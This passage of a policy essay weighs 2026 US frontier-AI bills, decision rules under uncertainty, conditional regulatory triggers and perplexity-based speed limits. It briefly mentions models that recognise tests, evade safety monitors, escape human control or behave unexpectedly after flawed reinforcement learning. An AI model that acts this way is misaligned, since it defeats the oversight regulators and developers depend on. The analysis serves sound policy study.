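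Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, but the earlier version shows how a burden on the government could work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A longer order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because the government would need little proof for a short pause and more for a long one. The July text would also have made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, which would have ruled out the approach Lutnick had used a month earlier.

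The routine assessments in that version are less convincing. The largest developers would hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, meaning good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet estimate either the benefits or the risk, so two honest assessors could easily disagree. Assessors would also have a reason to be lenient, since being too strict might lose them a client and they would have little to fear from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe. Under the July text in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard well above the ordinary civil one.

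Protections for developers can also go too far. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. But the government stopped two models in June with a letter, and any statute that requires officials to give reasons will make stopping a model harder than that. It matters more whether officials could still act in time on the kind of evidence they are likely to have.

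The MONITOR Act comes closest to medicines law. Hashim and colleagues regard it as a full licensing regime that would in effect give the administration's present practice a legal basis. It would meet the major questions objection, because Congress would have explicitly authorised approvals. It would also force a choice of standard, since every release would depend on that standard.

The SAFE AI Act would make the government less dependent on companies' evidence by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. One of its sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let the Center for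 AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. The imagined rule on unsupervised research, which lacked clear authority above, would then have it, and a court would turn to the evidence.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. For the first 18 months, the government would therefore have to make the case against a dangerous model. After that, developers would have to show that their models met a standard. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, this requirement would begin in the second half of 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI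 researchers.

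## How to choose when the odds are unknown

Passing none of the three federal bills would still be a choice, because companies would keep building more capable systems under existing law. Legislators would also be choosing without agreed odds, since the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate differed more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. The rules often lead to different choices, and using any of them still requires some knowledge.

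### Three policies in an invented example

Suppose a government has three options. It can restrict AI by forbidding companies to build more capable systems. It can prepare by hiring experts, gathering information and passing laws that give it standby powers, while development continues. Or it can wait and rely on existing law. The losses below are invented and use a scale on which 100 is the worst disaster.

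| Policy | Loss if AI proves benign | Loss if AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 20 | 30 |
| Prepare | 1 | 45 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

Restricting causes a loss of 20 even if AI is benign, because people go without its benefits. Preparing causes little loss by itself, but a prepared government still suffers some harm before it reacts.

*Expected loss* weights each loss by its probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 20 + 10p for restricting, 1 + 44p for preparing and 100p for waiting. Waiting is best when p is below about 2%, preparing is best from there to about 56%, and restricting is best above that. Two ministers who estimate p at 5% and 50% should therefore choose the same policy, so the government can choose with only a very rough estimate of p. But the ministers also have to agree on the losses, which are no easier to estimate.

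The *maximin* rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, picks the policy whose worst result is least bad, regardless of how likely that result is. The worst losses are 30 for restricting, 45 for preparing and 100 for waiting, so maximin picks restricting. The usual complaint is that it would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million.

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares the loss from each policy with the loss from the policy that would have been best in hindsight. The difference is the regret. The best policy in hindsight is to wait if AI is benign and to restrict it if it is dangerous.

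| Policy | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Prepare | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait | 0 | 70 | 70 |

This rule picks preparing because its greatest regret is the smallest. Awkwardly, adding an option that the rule doesn't pick can still change its choice. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide ban that would lose 40 if AI is benign and only 5 if it is dangerous. With the ban as an option, the greatest regret is 40 for preparing (if AI is dangerous), 25 for restricting, and 40 for the ban (if AI is benign). The rule therefore switches from preparing to restricting.

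### If the danger arrives quickly

Preparing does well in the example because a prepared government has time to react. Suppose instead that dangerous systems arrive so fast that officials use their standby powers too late. Preparing then loses 95 if AI is dangerous, almost as much as waiting. It has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 17% and 23%. Its greatest regret rises to 65, so restricting becomes the best option under minimax regret, as it already was under maximin.

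A government will usually be unsure how fast advanced AI will arrive, as well as how dangerous it will be. As fast arrival becomes more likely, preparing is the best choice over a narrower range.

| Chance that the danger, if real, arrives fast | Preparing has the lowest expected loss when p is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% to 56% |
| 50% | 3% to 32% |
| 90% | 9% to 24% |
| 100% | 17% to 23% |

Two ministers who both think there is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous may still need different policies, because they disagree about whether there will be time to react. The one who expects slow arrival should prepare, which has an expected loss of 18.6, compared with 24 for restricting. The one who expects fast arrival should restrict, because the expected loss from preparing rises to 38.6. They could argue for years about how dangerous AI is without discovering this disagreement.

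The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* discusses the disagreement between the *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually. It describes calling the two sides the "fast" and "slow" people as nearly right. They disagree mainly over whether AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, which would give institutions much less time to adapt.

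### Looking for a policy that rarely fails

Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, developed *robust decision-making*, a method that postpones the argument about probabilities. Its users test a policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then change the policy to remove those failures.

In the invented example, suppose the government can tolerate a loss of 50. Waiting exceeds that limit whenever AI is dangerous, but preparing exceeds it only if dangerous AI arrives fast. An analyst would try to fix that weakness in preparing, perhaps by adding a power to stop a model within days. If this raised the cost of preparing from 1 to 4 and limited the loss from dangerous AI to 48, however fast it arrived, the loss would never exceed 50. The amended policy's greatest regret would be 18, slightly less than the 20 for restriction.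 Such a power is plausible, since the export controls of June 2026 stopped two models within hours, but in practice it might also stop harmless ones.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a rule that would slow the leading AI companies. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. To prevent a foreign rival from catching up, it also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so both promises have to hold for every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

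In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as is acceptable without further safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times (log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8). If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in all. The company has 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the permitted 12-month delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17/30 ≈ 57%) for any rule to make the model acceptably safe without exceeding the permitted delay.

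A workable plan needs at most 21% more than that minimum. The company first does only safety research, then follows its normal development path. Its supply of chips has grown in the meantime, so development takes a smaller share of them and safety work can continue. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, one version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

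The percentages deserve little trust, because Gan took the 75% and other inputs from the AI Futures Project, whose judgments are far more pessimistic than most forecasts. The structure of the argument is more useful. A regulator needs a lower bound on how well safety research works, rather than a best estimate, but nobody has measured that bound.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. Suppose p is 30% in the slow version of the example, and a perfect test could reveal now whether AI is dangerous. The government would restrict AI only if the test showed danger, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9. Without the test, its best policy is preparing, with an expected loss of 14.2, so the test is worth 5.2. If danger would arrive fast, the best policy without the test is restricting, with an expected loss of 23. The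 test is then worth 14, although the government has less time to collect information.

Delay doesn't always create a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier work on investment to list what a real option requires: a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end. A government that waits without legal powers has no credible right to act later. If a system could escape human control while the government waits, the loss may not be limited.

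Climate economists have studied the same trade-off between acting early and waiting to learn more. Governments learn over time how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but the gas stays in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. With AI, learning about the most important dangers may be slow, because present systems provide little evidence about them, and the technology may change quickly.

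Both supporters and opponents of early restriction can appeal to option value. Opponents point out that laws are hard to repeal, and supporters reply that nobody can take back a dangerous system once copies have spread. The spread of a dangerous system is harder to reverse, because a legislature can repeal a bad law, however slowly. But a country that stops building AI may also lose engineers and influence that it cannot easily regain.

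### What the economic models assume

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, a planner decides when each sector should replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. The planner does not know whether a disaster is coming but grows more optimistic with each year that passes without one:

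μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

In this formula, μ₀ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is, and t is the number of years without one. Acemoglu and Lensman use 20% for μ₀ and 0.05 for λ, so a disaster that is coming would take 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

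If half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it and the damage were one to five times a sector's output, the best course in the model would be to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. A better technology calls for more caution in the model because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with a very prosperous future. This result holds only when the damage would exceed the benefits; otherwise, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

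The model's assumptions limit how well it applies to advanced AI. It assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If early use taught people more, small experiments would be more valuable, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. The model also leaves out rival countries and assumes that harm comes from sectors that have adopted the technology, but the 2026 break-ins happened during a developer's own tests. The model does support one practical measure, a rule that temporarily keeps a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors. Such a rule can be better than no rule if companies ignore part of the harm they cause.

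*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. It shows that the safest policy is an adaptive speed limit, in the sense that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however much more it stands to gain than society does. Under this policy, the regulator caps how far a company can scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. A company may go slower than the limit, but in the model it does so only when caution also benefits everyone else.

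But Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator sets the limit using a starting probability that the technology is dangerous. The guarantee protects against the regulator's ignorance about the company but not against a bad guess at that probability. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a competitor will ignore the limit.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth. He assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the extra year is worth the risk. As people grow richer they value life more, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is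 worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop after about four and a half years in Jones's main example, at a total risk of 4%. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the first answer from 40 years to none, because each year's loss (12%) would then exceed its gain (10%). Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

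A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because people who already have plenty gain little from more consumption but a lot from another century of life. The result supports the case for developing AI for its cures. However, in the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of delaying AI until safety research has reduced the risk, which is what most supporters of a pause propose.

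Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and estimates what protection is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. In the main calculation, spending can remove half of a 1% risk, and the best budget is 15.8% of national output every year for a decade. Across many combinations of assumptions, the best budget averages over 8%, and in most cases spending at least 1% is worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and the money achieves little. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes, so these figures support research into that question more than they support any particular budget.

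### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends waiting at length in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that the technology would cause serious harm. In his view, even inventors can't know in advance what a technology will be good for. People discover its uses, and learn to cope with its dangers, through trial and error. He argues that a government that bases policy on the worst case will prevent many of the best outcomes, and that courts can already punish fraud and compensate people injured by defective products. His favourite example is the internet, which the US government largely left alone in the 1990s.

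Winter and Bullock reject this position for transformative AI but concede much of the historical case for it. In their view, heavy regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also offers some formal support for acting after harm instead of before it. In its model of two competing lines of research with uncertain harms, liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

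Thierer could accept the arithmetic of the invented example but reject its numbers. If lost cures and lost growth added 40 to the loss from restricting in both cases, the losses would be 60 and 70, and preparing would beat restricting under all three rules, including maximin. If people adapted well to dangerous AI, the loss of 100 from waiting would also be an overestimate.

Thierer's case depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them in time. Winter and Bullock point out that almost nobody would let private buyers experiment with nuclear weapons, and they suspect that people who favor a hands-off approach to AI usually do so because they doubt it will become that powerful. Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, so he need not defend the sale of nuclear weapons, but the exception is of little use if the harm can't be proven until it happens.

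### The case for restricting now

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that extinction estimates are too unreliable for policy. He observes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise odds. He makes the maximin argument that when a new technology carries a substantial but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the approach with the best worst case. He concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces the risk, and that waiting for better numbers is a mistake.

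Tokson also denies that the estimates are baseless. Forecasters can split extinction into steps, such as the development of extremely capable AI, a failure to align it with human goals, and the destruction of a weaker species by a stronger one. Each step has some precedent, and forecasters can multiply the probabilities to get an estimate. This makes their reasoning easier to inspect, but it also multiplies their errors. If each of three probabilities could be twice as high as the forecaster thinks, the result could be eight times as high.

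Tokson's version of maximin is milder than the textbook rule. It applies only when the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, and Tokson accepts that the benefits of AI might outweigh the dangers. As a small first step, Tokson recommended California's SB 1047, which would not have applied to most AI development.

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, goes much further. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that no one should build AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He says people could not control such a system because they could neither understand nor predict it, and that even an obedient one could put most people out of work or give a few companies power over everyone else. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to make developers strictly liable for harm from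 the most dangerous systems. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Aguirre expects people to keep most of AI's benefits through "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but never combine all three properties. For example, a program that searches for new drugs can be brilliant at chemistry and still leave every decision to scientists. If Aguirre is right, the invented example overstates the losses from restricting. Reducing both losses by 15, to 5 and 15, would give restricting the lowest expected loss once p exceeded about 12%, and it would also be the best choice under minimax regret. Aguirre also argues that the restriction keeps a choice open, since people could still decide to build more powerful systems once they knew how to do so safely.

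The weak point is that tools might not remain tools. Customers tend to prefer agents, and a company that connected several narrow systems might recreate the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent. The more strictly governments enforce the boundary between tools and agents, the more benefits they would lose.

The best reply to maximin is that restriction may also have a catastrophic worst case. Winter and Bullock argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped, so a ban might not lower the long-term risk. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a richer society can spend more on avoiding disasters. In the invented example, if restricting could also lead to a loss of 100, maximin would favor preparing. If every policy could end in catastrophe, maximin would give no reason to prefer one over another.

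This reply shows that maximin doesn't automatically favor restriction, but it doesn't show that the dangers on each side are equally likely. Regulators would still have to compare the chance that AI prevents a pandemic with the chance that it causes one, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. An international agreement, which Aguirre also proposes, would reduce the danger from foreign rivals if countries could verify compliance.

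### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's own proposal, which they call *radical optionality*, is the fullest case for preparing. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm will follow, or how best to respond. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the expertise, information channels and legal powers to regulate well later.

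They call the approach radical because of how much effort they want governments to make. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth its cost if it had a 5% chance of improving the outcome of a change as large as the industrial revolution. Jones's calculations support such large spending if it is effective. But large stakes can justify almost anything, including a ban, so the argument favours preparation only if preparing hinders innovation very little.

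Some preparatory measures probably impose little burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Hiring experts costs taxpayers money but doesn't slow developers. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome, and the Institute for Law & AI, where both work, acknowledges that safety and innovation sometimes conflict. In the invented example, preparing minimises the maximum regret only if it costs less than 6, so a programme that began with emailed reports and grew into a licensing system could lose its main advantage.

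Winter and Bullock answer several objections, including that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the officials, and that powers to gather information and run tests are hard to abuse. Clark, in *Import AI 456*, supports their recommendations but doubts this answer, because a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters intended. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in limiting such powers, but events bore out the warning a month later, when the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models. The episode also supports Winter and Bullock, since officials with better information and a purpose-built power might not have needed to stretch export controls.

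Winter and Bullock answer the objection that flexible agencies weaken democracy by arguing that an unprepared government is more likely to seize control of AI in a panic. Because they also see a danger of government abuse, they leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposal and suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Some writers would rely on private regulators instead. Winter and Bullock reply that a competent public office would still have to license those regulators, and that an industry group cannot force a reckless company to obey. They also object to strict rules now on practical grounds. The European approach risks creating rules before regulators have the expertise to enforce them, according to the summary of a discussion with Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*.

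Winter and Bullock's weakest answer concerns speed. The AI Futures Project's essay allowed two to ten years before AI begins to improve itself, and its forecast of November 2026 is near the short end of that range. If the short end is right, capacity that takes years to build may arrive too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if dire risks appear, and that governments might then have to regulate directly. But preparation worked in the invented example only with a power to stop a model within days, which is close to the emergency power they leave out. Including that power would protect against advanced AI arriving quickly, but it would also increase the risk of abuse. A short time limit and prompt court review would reduce that risk but not remove it.

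Preparation also depends on someone deciding when to act. Bullock (2026) concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to justify regulation. One reader replied that this decision is the harder problem. Another noted that, since the Supreme Court's ruling of 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and doubted that such an agency could keep an expert staff. An agency with good information and adequate powers could therefore still fail to act because the president objected. Winter and Bullock suggest writing some rules in advance that take effect when a stated condition is met. This would leave less to the judgment of whoever is in office, but they do not say what the condition should be.

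## Rules that change when the facts change

A legislature can vote now on a rule that takes effect when a stated condition is met, without setting a date. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". Legislators still have to choose the condition, which is hard, as the two conditions that AI companies debated most in late 2026 show.

### The parts of a conditional rule

Suppose a law delays the release of any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The law needs an indicator, such as how often novices using the model complete harmless versions of the laboratory steps. It also needs a threshold, perhaps twice the success rate of novices who have only the internet. The developer, a licensed laboratory or a government institute must do the measuring. Crossing the threshold must have a consequence, here a delay until the developer's safeguards pass a test. The developer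 also needs a way to contest the result, such as a retest by a second laboratory within 30 days.

With this kind of rule, nobody has to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes decision trees of such rules, with one set of measures if AI destroys jobs and another if it creates them. It also recommends sliding scales, which tighten a duty gradually as models improve. But drafters must still guess what the harm will look like. A test of whether a model can help make weapons won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a test of one model can miss an ability that appears only when several agents work together.

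The line must also be low enough to leave time to act. Suppose the danger begins when models can complete tasks that take a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months (2^(6/3.6)) and tenfold in a year. Officials who need six months to apply the consequence would then have to set the line at about 126 hours, and those who need a year would have to set it at 40 hours, roughly what the leading models could already manage in November 2026.

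Indicators also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model of 2020 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and a law that applied only to models scoring at least 95% would never take effect. Tests that use longer tasks also reach their limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks.

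### When half the alarms are false

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, of which two are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it produces 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms a year and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false ones. The test classifies about 95% of the models correctly, yet about half of its alarms are false because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

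| Dangerous models among 40 a year | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| One every five years | 0.18 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Two | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% |
| Ten | 9 | 1.5 | 86% |

A legislature that acts before any dangerous model exists starts in the first row. After three years, its officials will have delayed about six harmless products and found no danger. The developers know exactly how much the delays cost them. Even a true alarm is hard to defend afterwards, because nothing happens if the precaution works. Legislators could easily lose patience and weaken the rule shortly before it is needed.

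In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Officials stopped the campaign after several hundred recipients developed a paralysing illness. The decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable on the evidence available, but the next administration still dismissed the head of the Centers for Disease Control.

A rule can be worth having even if it produces false alarms. If half the alarms are true, delaying every flagged model is worthwhile as long as a dangerous release would do more than about twice the harm of a delay. If only 8% are true, a dangerous release would have to do more than 12 times the harm of a delay. A one-month delay could be justified in either case if the danger is a model that helps people make weapons, but a permanent ban on every flagged model would be much harder to justify.

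A second test would remove most of the false alarms. If the second test is as accurate as the first and a model must fail both, there are 1.62 true alarms a year and only 0.1 false ones. However, requiring a model to fail both tests means missing a dangerous one about every two and a half years, compared with every five years for one test. The calculation also assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if a model that recognises one test will recognise the other. Legislators can limit the damage from errors by attaching a short pause to the first alarm and a heavier consequence to a confirmed one.

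### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic's safety policy contains a conditional rule about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amended S-1 dated 10 November 2026, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

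Acting on an expectation gives a company more time to prepare, and it avoids arguments over whether existing models have reached the threshold, like the one METR and Anthropic had already had about the models of mid-July. But it also makes the trigger a forecast, which conditional rules are supposed to avoid. If a statute used the same wording, a company that wanted to postpone its obligations could lower its forecast, and no inspector could prove the forecast wrong at the time.

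The incentives would change too. In a securities filing, a company risks lawsuits from investors if it leaves out a danger and has less to fear from mentioning one too many. If declaring a danger led to legal restrictions on its research, the company would have a reason not to declare it. Skladany also objects to relying on companies' if-then pledges because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let a private company decide how much safety is enough.

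A statute could instead tie its triggers to figures that outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so a regulator would need someone else to repeat the measurement. The company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

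### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed an indicator that depends less on judgment in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggesting common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stop at each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called on AI labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

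Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator takes the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all *n* tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better.

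OpenAI reports its models' loss, also called log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, or a probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be. A regulatory limit at that loss would be a precaution against unknown abilities, since nobody has linked that level to a particular danger.

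Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains how to put the results of different tests on one scale.

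The last two columns of the table apply two invented limits, a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 140.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | If loss may not fall below 0.89 | If the score may not exceed 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

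The two limits give opposite results for three of the four models. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so loss would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the number. They could train a model in a way that raises its measured loss without making it any weaker, at almost no cost, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, which would make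 its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

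Different companies' figures are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one developer's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's divides it into 130, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range that Pachocki expects to bring new abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. Counting loss per character would remove that difference, but the companies would also need a shared test text. OpenAI currently uses its own internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026).

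Kaplan therefore has a commercial reason to oppose a simple limit. The main objection still holds because it concerns OpenAI's models and loss figures, although the capability scores are Anthropic's. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances beyond pre-training and proposed using other measurements alongside it.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using, and that progress could jump once someone lifted or broke it. In their view, this would make the limit harmful only if the jump outweighed the time gained. They also think further training of existing models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on pre-training would come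 too late to prevent one.

Kaplan would track three other things: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to watch AI's share of development work and whether monitoring is improving. These measures are closer to the dangers legislators care about. But all three of Kaplan's require a finished model, whereas a developer can estimate loss from a training plan. Regulators could therefore use predicted loss as a first filter, like training compute, and use the other measures to decide what happens next.

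*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers useful tests for any such definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow progress even if companies relabel their work, and experts should largely agree on how to apply it. When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as dangerous than dangerous work as harmless. That preference is reasonable for a limit on computing power, but a release rule built on it would produce more false alarms and lose support faster.

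### Powers to amend and duties to review

Legislators who choose the wrong measure need a way to correct it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The act also counts later training, which may put some of these models above the threshold, but in its first year the law may have missed several of the models it was meant to cover.

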